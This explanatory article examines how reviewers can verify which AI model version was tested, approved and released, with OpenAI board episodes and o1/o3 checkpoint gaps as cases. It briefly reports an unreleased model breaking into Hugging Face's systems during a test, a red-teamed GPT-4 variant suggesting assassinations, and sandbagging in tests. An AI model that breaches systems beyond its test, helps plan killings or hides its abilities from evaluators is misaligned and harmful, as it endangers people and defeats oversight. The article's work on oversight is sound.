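# Verifying that the AI model a board reviewed is the model that was tested and released

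## Model versions and the bodies that review them

Verifying the identity of an AI model means establishing whether the model a developer tested for safety, the one its board or another reviewer approved and the one its customers use are the same and, if not, exactly how they differ. It does not assess the quality of the tests. Verification is needed because developers produce many versions of a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and the software that runs them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months. The developer saves many versions along the way, retrains some, compresses others and puts a few on sale, and the public tends to know them all by one name.

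### From one training run to many models

Engineers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Checkpoints from the same run can differ a good deal in ability, so it matters which one the testers get. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that might cause severe harm, OpenAI itself picks "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess when it expects a model to be dangerous before release.

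A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. From one checkpoint, the developer can make several variants, which are forms of the model that differ in training or safeguards. The ordinary commercial variant refuses to help with a nerve agent, for example, while a helpful-only variant answers because it was trained to follow requests without refusing harmful ones. Testers want the helpful-only variant because refusals hide what the model knows, and a determined attacker may find a way past them. OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version that rarely refuses, which it says may have to be a separate variant. It has dropped its older practice of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it now considers flawed, and has staff assess each safeguard separately. A capability result from OpenAI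 may therefore describe a variant that no ordinary customer will use.

Developers also make copies of a model that cost less to run. Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer digits, which shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes nearly every number in the file but usually has a small effect on the answers. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures for copies that it has distilled, fine-tuned (trained a little further) or quantized if the original fell short of the framework's "High" capability threshold, unless there is reason to think that capability has risen significantly. That seems sensible for capability, since compression rarely makes a model more able, but it doesn't establish whether the compressed copy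 still refuses what the original refused.

Developers label the models they sell in two ways. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, which often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Their clearest example is "deepseek-chat", an identifier that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered continuously since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the underlying model. A test result for "deepseek-chat" is therefore of little use without a date, and even with one the reader has to work out which version the name referred to on that date.

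### What a hash can settle

Software engineers have long had a way of telling whether two files are identical. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. These are the first sixteen characters that SHA-256, a standard method of computing hashes, gives for two words that differ in a single capital letter:

```
hello  →  2cf24dba5fb0a30e
Hello  →  185f8db32271fe25
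```

The same method works on a file of weights. If a tester writes the file's hash in the report, anyone who later holds a file can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how Git, the system in which most programmers store versions of their code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash of its content. The identifier therefore always refers to the same content. Programmers can also name commits with branches and tags. A branch moves on to newer commits by design, while a tag marks a fixed point by convention, although someone with the right permissions can move or delete it. A model alias behaves much like a branch. A model snapshot is closer to a tag, because it stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps it fixed, and customers have to trust the provider to do so.

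Customers who use a model over the internet can't compute its hash because they don't have the file. A quantized copy has an entirely different hash from the original even when the two give nearly the same answers, so a mismatch proves that something changed but not whether the change is important. A hash of the weights also can't detect changes to other parts of the system.

### Why the system can change while the weights stay the same

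That last limit is serious because users of a commercial model never interact with the weights alone. A user's question goes to a configuration, which is everything that shapes the answer. It includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the provider puts before every conversation), the safety classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers for misuse), any tools such as web search, the routing that decides which model handles a request, the settings, and the serving software and hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers assemble these parts when a request arrives and update them on separate schedules, often without changing the model's public name.

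Suppose a provider loosens a classifier on a Wednesday because it was blocking too many chemistry students. The model's weights and their hash are the same on Thursday as on Tuesday, but a question that the service blocked on Tuesday may now get a full answer. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it is undisclosed. They observe that current governance rules focus mainly on the weights, although many changes happen in the layers around them. Their scheme also includes a third layer, in which the same model can behave differently in a company's chatbot and through its API, the interface that programmers use.

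Ristea and Mavroudis write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that a name *i* refers to in a context *c*, such as a time, a region or a type of account. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A safety claim is bound if the name it uses refers to a configuration and is stable over all the contexts in which people mean to rely on the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration that somebody tested, but a later reader cannot determine which configuration that was. In the classifier example, a claim about the service is bound for Monday and Tuesday but unbound for the week.

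The definition is imprecise because it counts only a "materially different" configuration as a change. A new batch of servers probably is not material and a new system prompt probably is, but someone has to decide which differences count, and usually only the provider can see both those that do and those that don't.

### Who reviews a release, and what they see

Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest numbered version dates from April 2025, staff run automated tests on a model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee with members from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model may have crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route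 to harm, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation.

The chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The same office appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group taking part. So the group, which reads the test results most closely, can advise on the decision but not veto it.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced with the first version of its framework that its board could hold back a model even after management had judged it safe, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). A month earlier, the board had briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. There were also disputes in this period over what directors had known about GPT-4. In May 2024, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which "performs oversight of major model releases"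 (OpenAI, 2025). Altman led the committee at first but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024), the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

The 2025 framework still lets the board reverse a decision, and OpenAI referred readers to that passage in May 2026, when it published a companion document for regulators (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, "supposedly has an effective approval right" over releases. The framework, however, does not require directors to approve a release in advance. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review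 decisions and require reports from management, while the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". This power is useful only if directors hear of the decision in time and know which model it concerns. OpenAI promises them reports but does not mention access to the model itself, and the framework's list of what a Safeguards Report should contain does not include an identifier for the exact version.

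These arrangements are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A review just before release comes too late to prevent an accident of that kind. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI had set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Earlier review is probably safer, but it makes it harder to verify that the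 model reviewed is the one tested and released, because the training run is still producing new checkpoints.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, organises its reviews differently. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and the policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Since version 3.0, the central document has been a Risk Report covering all the models the company has deployed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, receives regular briefings, can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the trustees and the board must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. A report on every deployed model gives trustees a better view of the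 company's total risk, but it is a less natural place to look for the exact snapshot behind one test result. Version 3.3 does, however, refine how Anthropic issues updates on individual models.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists internal and external oversight among the features the policies share, but stresses that each policy has its own approach. Readers therefore can't infer from OpenAI's chain of sign-off who approves a release at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

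Outside evaluators take part largely at the developer's invitation. OpenAI commits to working with third parties when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". Regulators mostly receive documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to recording its risk assessments in model reports used to comply with European and Californian rules. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes, so two boards now have a say over the same models. The public gets the system card, the developer's published account of a model's capabilities and safety tests, which OpenAI reserves the right to redact.

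Nearly everyone in this chain therefore works from a description that someone else wrote. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents.

### Four questions to keep apart

A sentence such as "the board approved the model after it passed its safety tests" runs together four questions that can have four different answers:

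1. Which version did the testers test?
2. What did the test find?
3. Which version did the reviewers approve?
4. Which version do users now reach?

In a hypothetical case, testers in March examine a helpful-only variant of a checkpoint and find that it falls below the danger threshold. In April the developer trains the model for a few more weeks, and the chief executive, who has seen the March results, approves the resulting snapshot. The board's committee reads a summary that gives only the product's name. By July the alias points to a quantized copy of a later snapshot, behind a new classifier. Nobody has lied. The March finding may well hold for the July system too, but that is an inference that depends on how much the extra training, the quantization and the classifier changed the system.

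Ristea and Mavroudis similarly split any safety claim into two assertions. The first is that someone evaluated a configuration and found that it had some property. The second is that the model people use elsewhere under the same name is that configuration. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, so even an excellent evaluation doesn't show that the model in use is the one evaluated. Complete records of which file went where also can't make up for a bad test.

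The answers to the four questions can differ for good reasons. Developers test helpful-only variants deliberately, and patching a classifier after release is often prudent. The differences become a problem when a reviewer does not know about them or cannot find out how large they are. Another problem arises when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. This can happen even when the answer to all four questions is the same version, and OpenAI tracks it separately as sandbagging.

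## What OpenAI's board was told and shown about GPT-4

OpenAI is the best-documented case of these questions arising inside a company, because former directors, former executives and one outside tester have described what its board knew about GPT-4. Their accounts cover the period from August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, to November 2023, when the directors briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

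OpenAI's board of directors governed the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had also set up a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review AI systems before release. The directors depended largely on Altman and his staff to tell them what the panel had decided, and most of the disputes are about what Altman told them or left out.

The evidence varies in strength. Several former insiders testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. There are also two journalistic investigations. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* published hers in 2025 as an excerpt from a book about Altman. It was based on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Ronan Farrow and Andrew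 Marantz published theirs in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, using memos by OpenAI staff. The memo writers included Ilya Sutskever, who as a director voted to remove Altman, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The people behind the interviews and memos were not under oath, and some had fallen out with Altman.

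### A tester's warning in autumn 2022

The only source for the earliest episode is Nathan Labenz, who described it in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay he published days after Altman's removal. Labenz, whose company Waymark was an early OpenAI customer, recalls that OpenAI emailed him access to the model now known as GPT-4 in August 2022. It impressed him so much that he asked whether he could join a safety review. OpenAI put him on its red team, a group of testers who looked for dangerous behaviour. By his count, the team had about 30 members, half of them active. OpenAI told them that it would not launch the model right away and that they did not have the final version. Labenz says he worked on the project 80 hours a week for two months.

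Labenz first used a version that OpenAI had trained to be "purely helpful", which would now be called a helpful-only variant. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. Late in the project, the team received a second version with "-safety" in its name. OpenAI said it expected this version to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. Labenz asked it how to kill the most people possible, and he reports that it failed the test.

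The first result is unsurprising for a helpful-only variant. The failure of the "-safety" version is more troubling because OpenAI had said it would refuse. But this was one version from one stage of development, and OpenAI kept working. When the company launched ChatGPT a few weeks later, using the weaker GPT-3.5, Labenz found its safeguards far more effective than those he had seen on the red team. However, his prompt for writing fraudulent messages worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused the original wording but complied with a subtler one.

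Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company did not have the model under control. He also asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, and OpenAI would not tell him. Friends in AI safety research suggested he talk to a board member. The one he reached, whom he does not name, had seen a demo of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the board member looked into his warning, OpenAI's staff told her he was not to be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would take the matter up internally.

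Labenz had a grievance, and his essay includes no document confirming the conversation. But he praised much of OpenAI's later safety work and wrote that he would trust Altman more than most people with decisions about AI. He did not accuse anyone of showing the director a misleading demo, and he blamed her as well as the company because she sat on the board and had not bothered to try the model.

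The director checked an outsider's warning by asking the people it was about. They may have had good reason to distrust someone who had discussed confidential work, but their opinion of Labenz had no bearing on whether the "-safety" version would explain how to kill people. She could have found that out by prompting that version herself.

### Three enhancements and one approval

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to the board, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Zilis now works for a company of Musk's and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. However, Hagey also reported that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI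 #12*.

According to Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors discussed GPT-4 that winter, and Altman told them that the joint panel with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The account in the *New Yorker* investigation is similar. In Farrow's description, relayed by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Altman assured the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.

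The two versions are consistent but may not be independent, because Toner made the discovery and both investigations could have relied on her or on the same documents. The public has two pieces of serious reporting on this episode but no published approval record.

If the reporting is right, Altman's statement was false, but he may not have lied. He might have misunderstood a colleague, or thought the panel had already given an approval that he only expected. Toner came to a harsher view of him over time. In a public account covered by Fortune (2024), she said that he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern, and that all four directors who dismissed him had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

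At the trial, Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. That statement does not explain how he came to report three approvals.

Toner also testified by deposition about the quality of the reviews. According to the live coverage in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. In her view, even a genuine approval from 2022 was only modest evidence of safety. The directors still needed to know whether the safety board had approved the feature, because approval at least meant that people outside the product team had looked at it.

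### The test in India

Microsoft was meanwhile testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in its search engine Bing. Members of the public in India were using it by November 2022, three months before Microsoft announced the new Bing, and early complaints show that it was already behaving erratically (Windows Central, *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*).

The test reportedly used GPT-4 and went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Reports differ over whether Altman or Microsoft was mainly responsible. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman let Microsoft go ahead and did not tell the directors about the breach. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected and then let the matter drop.

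The reports agree that the directors did not learn of the test from Altman. Madhyamam Online reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The site also quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton, who said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

In early 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be accurate about 2020, but it does not identify the model that users in India had two years later. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft eventually confirmed that they had.

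The use of GPT-4 in India is one of the better-established facts in the record, because the company admitted it after earlier denying it and had little to gain by doing so. The admission does not settle whether the panel had approved the test, and the evidence on that question is still journalists' reporting.

Of all the episodes, the Indian test comes closest to a dispute about a model's identity. The name Sydney worked much like an alias, because the product's underlying model had changed since 2020. A person in India who typed a question into Bing could not tell which model answered it, and a reporter who asked the company got a wrong answer. The change could go unnoticed without a secret swap because the product's name did not reveal it.

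### The lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

The best evidence concerns a later model than GPT-4. On 6 May 2026 the court in Oakland played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had gone to Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and confirmed that his position and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*). She reportedly also said she had put the model through review anyway.

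Press accounts of the deposition refer only to "a new AI model", but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI introduced at its developer conference in November 2023. Hagey had reported the same exchange a year earlier, with the same people and the same claim. In Mowshowitz's summary, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go before the joint panel, and the head lawyer denied saying so. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, also named GPT-4 Turbo when he questioned a witness about a missing safety review. The episode therefore did not concern the features that Altman had discussed with the directors in December 2022, although short retellings can easily confuse the two.

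Accounts conflict over whether GPT-4 Turbo then got a safety review. Molo contended that Altman had released it without one, and Mowshowitz also writes of a decision not to take it to the panel, which he considers "not crazy" in itself. Murati reportedly testified that the model did get a review. Her testimony is better evidence because she was the executive responsible and spoke under penalty of perjury. Molo is a lawyer, and he made his claim as a premise in a question to an expert who had no knowledge of the events. But Murati's testimony would not establish that the version reviewed was the one OpenAI put on sale.

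Murati had reasons to criticize Altman. She had left OpenAI to start a competing company, and she accused him of setting executives against one another. But according to The Standard, she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. That makes it harder to dismiss her account as part of a campaign against him.

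The expert Molo questioned was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He said that a board could not accept the release of a model without a required review and with a false statement that no review was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. He considered it equally unacceptable not to give directors complete and reliable information. Schizer was assuming that Musk's side would prove its facts, and it was paying him $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian news site. His principle is still sound, because directors who learn only afterwards that a model was harmless have been lucky and may not hear of the next problem in time.

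### What the review and the trial settled

When the directors removed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. McCauley said in her deposition that the board had developed "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the directors informed.

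The law firm WilmerHale then investigated Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had not removed him over concerns about product safety. OpenAI published a summary of these conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

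That finding is evidence against the theory that the directors thought GPT-4 too dangerous to release. People sometimes read it as a rebuttal of the stories about GPT-4, but neither Toner's account nor Murati's requires that theory. A director can lose faith in a chief executive for reporting two approvals that did not exist, without believing that either feature was dangerous. Mowshowitz, who thinks the dismissal was justified, also argues that Altman's conduct caused it, not a dispute about AI safety.

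The trial also ended without a finding on whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, which in any case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

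### False approvals and substituted models

None of these accounts includes an allegation that anyone showed OpenAI's directors a doctored model or secretly swapped one model for another. There appears to be no documented case of any company deliberately doing this to its board. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, since a director who sees a model only in a demo would be unlikely to notice. In the known failures, the directors instead heard that the panel had approved features when it had not, or heard nothing.

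A record of the panel's decisions would have corrected Altman's statement about the three enhancements, because the statement was about those decisions. It would not have been corrected even if OpenAI had been able to prove in December 2022 exactly which weights were running on its servers.

The demo that Labenz's director saw was a poor source for other reasons. The presenter normally chooses the version, settings and questions. At least two versions of GPT-4 existed that autumn, the purely helpful one and the "-safety" one. Both could presumably have summarised a report or written a computer program. They were meant to differ in how they answered dangerous requests, which a presenter has little reason to include. A director could have watched an excellent demo without learning which version she was seeing, which one the red team had tested or which one customers would eventually get.

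She would have learned more by using the model herself. She could have typed in Labenz's question about killing people, seen the answer, and gained a sense of the model's ability, which Labenz thought even OpenAI's staff underestimated. But she would have been using whatever version the company gave her, and unless she noted its identifier, she could not have connected what she saw to the red team's results or to the product released the following March.

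An oral assurance such as "The panel has approved three enhancements" is more useful than a demo because it is a definite claim that somebody can check. But it covers only the reviewers' decision, and it doesn't specify which checkpoint they reviewed. An enhancement is a change to a configuration, and the same feature can be safer on one checkpoint than on another. Suppose the panel approved a feature in October after trying it on that month's checkpoint, and engineers then attached it to a December checkpoint with different training. A chief executive could truthfully tell the directors that the panel had approved the feature, and they could still believe, wrongly, that the panel had examined the December system.

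Toner was right to ask for the documents. They did not depend on Altman's memory or good faith, and they showed that his count was wrong. They could not show why it was wrong or whether the approved enhancement worked safely. They could show whether engineers changed the enhancement after approval only if the panel had recorded which version it examined and someone had compared that version with the one in use.

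Toner compared the features that Altman claimed the panel had approved with those it had really approved, and found two that it had not. This method could not reveal a release that Altman had made no claim about. The Indian test, if the reporting is right, was such a release, and it reached users without the panel's approval. To find it, Toner would have needed a list of everything that OpenAI and Microsoft had put in front of users, which only the two companies could have compiled. McCauley found out because somebody happened to mention the test to her.

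The same comparison would work for exemptions such as the one Altman described to Murati. If the lawyers had really exempted GPT-4 Turbo, the model would have appeared in *D* without a matching entry in *A*, and the directors could have asked who had granted the exemption and why. Murati could ask Kwon directly because she was a senior executive who worked with him. Most directors don't work alongside executives in this way, and they would first have had to know that someone had claimed an exemption.

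Even complete lists would help only if their entries were specific. If *A* and *D* each contained only the entry "GPT-4", they would match even if the panel had examined the version that Labenz tested in October while Microsoft was serving a different one in India.

A board oversees a company's managers and does not do their work, as Schizer told the jury, and directors who examined every feature would soon be running the company. This is a reasonable objection to expecting directors to check such things, but Toner asked only for evidence of a decision that the chief executive had already reported to her. A short approval record, made at the time and naming the exact version, would have answered her without requiring her to evaluate the model.

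## When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

An approval record can name an exact version that differs from the released one, because developers often begin safety tests before they finish training and then release a later checkpoint than the one tested. OpenAI has acknowledged doing this with at least three models: o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (early 2025).

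### Why tests fall behind training

Some automated tests take only hours, but tests that involve people take much longer. OpenAI gave outside red teamers successive snapshots of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, from October until early December 2024. It also had 46 biology experts compare thousands of answers about dangerous laboratory work, according to the system card published with the model on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). Automated tests can be slow too. MLE-bench gives a model 24 hours or more for each of 75 data-science competitions.

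Training continues after testing begins. The late changes are mostly post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training is quick compared with the original run, so a team can keep improving a model until shortly before launch. Testing is meant to prompt some of these changes. Red teamers report faults so that engineers can correct them, and the corrected model is no longer the one the red teamers tested.

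A team with a set launch date and a newer, better checkpoint than the one it tested can delay the launch, sell the tested model or apply the old results to the new one. Applying the old results is cheapest, and it is defensible if the team has good reason to think the new checkpoint is not much more dangerous than the tested one.

### OpenAI's o1

When OpenAI released o1, readers of the system card noticed that the model seemed worse than o1-preview, which it replaced. OpenAI measures hacking ability partly with competition problems. o1 solved 46% of the problems at high-school level and 13% at both university and professional level, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks, o1 scored 40.9% and o1-preview 41.3%. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had quantized the new model too heavily or cut its thinking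 time.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained in a reply that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. He wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way" and that he wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the fullest criticism of the episode.

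OpenAI had barely disclosed the difference in the original card. It called the tested model "near-final" in the chapter on dangerous capabilities and noted elsewhere that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint", but it named neither. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2024) added a section that named two checkpoints and listed which tests it had run on each. By then the company was already selling a third version, which OpenAI (2024) had announced on 17 December.

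| Version | What OpenAI used it for | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| o1-near-final-checkpoint | Dangerous-capability tests and external red teaming | 40.9% |
| o1-dec5-release | Tests of refusals, visible reasoning and languages; launch in ChatGPT | No score in the card |
| o1-2024-12-17 | Sale to programmers from 17 December; planned for ChatGPT | 48.9% |

OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same and the later training had only improved how well it followed instructions and kept to a required format. But OpenAI had also written that o1-preview beat the tested checkpoint at hacking largely because it followed instructions better. The later training had therefore improved the skill that OpenAI blamed for the low score, so the released model would presumably have done better on the hacking problems. The card contains no hacking result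 for the released model.

The SWE-bench scores suggest how large such a gain can be. OpenAI uses that test when it judges whether a model could act dangerously on its own, and the 17 December snapshot scored eight points higher than the checkpoint in the card. OpenAI reported the same 41.3% for o1-preview both times, so it probably ran the test the same way. It described the new snapshot as "maintaining the frontier capabilities" evaluated in the card. That may be true of the risk category, but it's a poor description of a score that rose by a fifth. OpenAI stated in a footnote to the updated card that its contents did not cover the 17 December model.

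Roon also gave a reason for not rerunning the tests. He said that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that it ran the dangerous-capability tests to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do. Mowshowitz replied that testing a weaker checkpoint can't certify this. A low score on a weaker model gives a lower bound on what the release can do, whereas a safety decision needs an upper bound. OpenAI had also called its results a lower bound, for the separate reason that better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

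Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. So he guessed, and he seems to have been wrong in both directions. He presumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had written that it was an earlier checkpoint. He also assumed that the tests of harmful requests had used the older model, but OpenAI's later update assigned them to the release. His title therefore overstates the problem, since part of the card was about o1. But he had read the card closely enough to write thousands of words on it, and he still couldn't match the results to the models, which two checkpoint names would have let him do.

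OpenAI was probably still right to release o1. Under the rules then in force, it could release a model whose risk, after safeguards, it rated "medium" or below. It had rated the tested checkpoint "low" for hacking and for autonomy, so the released model would have broken the rule in those areas only if its risk were two levels higher. The margin was one level for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which were already rated "medium". Mowshowitz wrote that he would not be surprised if o1 deserved a "medium" in more areas, but that a "high" would surprise him. He worried that OpenAI would make the same mistakes with a later model that was closer to the limit.

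### o3 and Llama 4 Maverick

The tested version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, was stronger than the released one. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. It ran the test at two levels of computing power that OpenAI had chosen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing.

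OpenAI released o3 the following April. In ARC Prize's tests, the released model scored 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on the medium one (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). On the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize did not give that setting an official score. On the medium setting, o3 left seven puzzles unanswered, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. If it had answered all seven correctly, it would still have scored only 60%.

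OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing power for each question, was tuned for chat and other products, and could take in images, which the preview could not. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the release on them directly. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize could not measure their effects separately.

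The mathematics results are harder to interpret. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult test made by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested the released model in April and found about 10%, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing or better supporting software, or run a different set of problems (180 in the older edition and 290 in the newer one). According to the same report, OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's, so more computing might explain most of the gap, even if the tested and released models were identical. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* concluded that readers should check the version numbers of both the model and the test. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access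 to part of it, so Epoch AI is not fully independent either.

Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released o3 for speed and everyday usefulness, and that its benchmark results might differ from those in the December demonstration. This disappointed customers who had read the December headlines, but it matters much less for safety, because someone who judged o3's dangers from the preview would have overestimated them. OpenAI also reviewed the April release under its own framework. According to the o3 system card, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three tracked categories.

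Meta's case, also from April 2025, involved a popularity ranking. Visitors to the website LMArena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Meta promoted the ranking of an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, then admitted that this was not the version it had made available to developers. LMArena's ranking is not a safety test, so the episode shows only that the model voters liked and the model developers received can be different versions under the same name.

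A developer gains by submitting its best-scoring version when it wants to top a ranking, and a weak version when it needs a low danger rating. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the weaker o1 checkpoint to get a lower rating. It published results that made its new flagship look worse than the old one, which is evidence against a cover-up.

### How developers have reported checkpoints since

OpenAI handled its next model better. The *o3 mini system card* names both a near-final checkpoint and the launched one from the start. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, and ran every other test on the final model. This division is sensible because the tests left on the older checkpoint were the ones that depend on people's time. OpenAI again wrote that the older results remained valid, but did not explain how it determined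 this.

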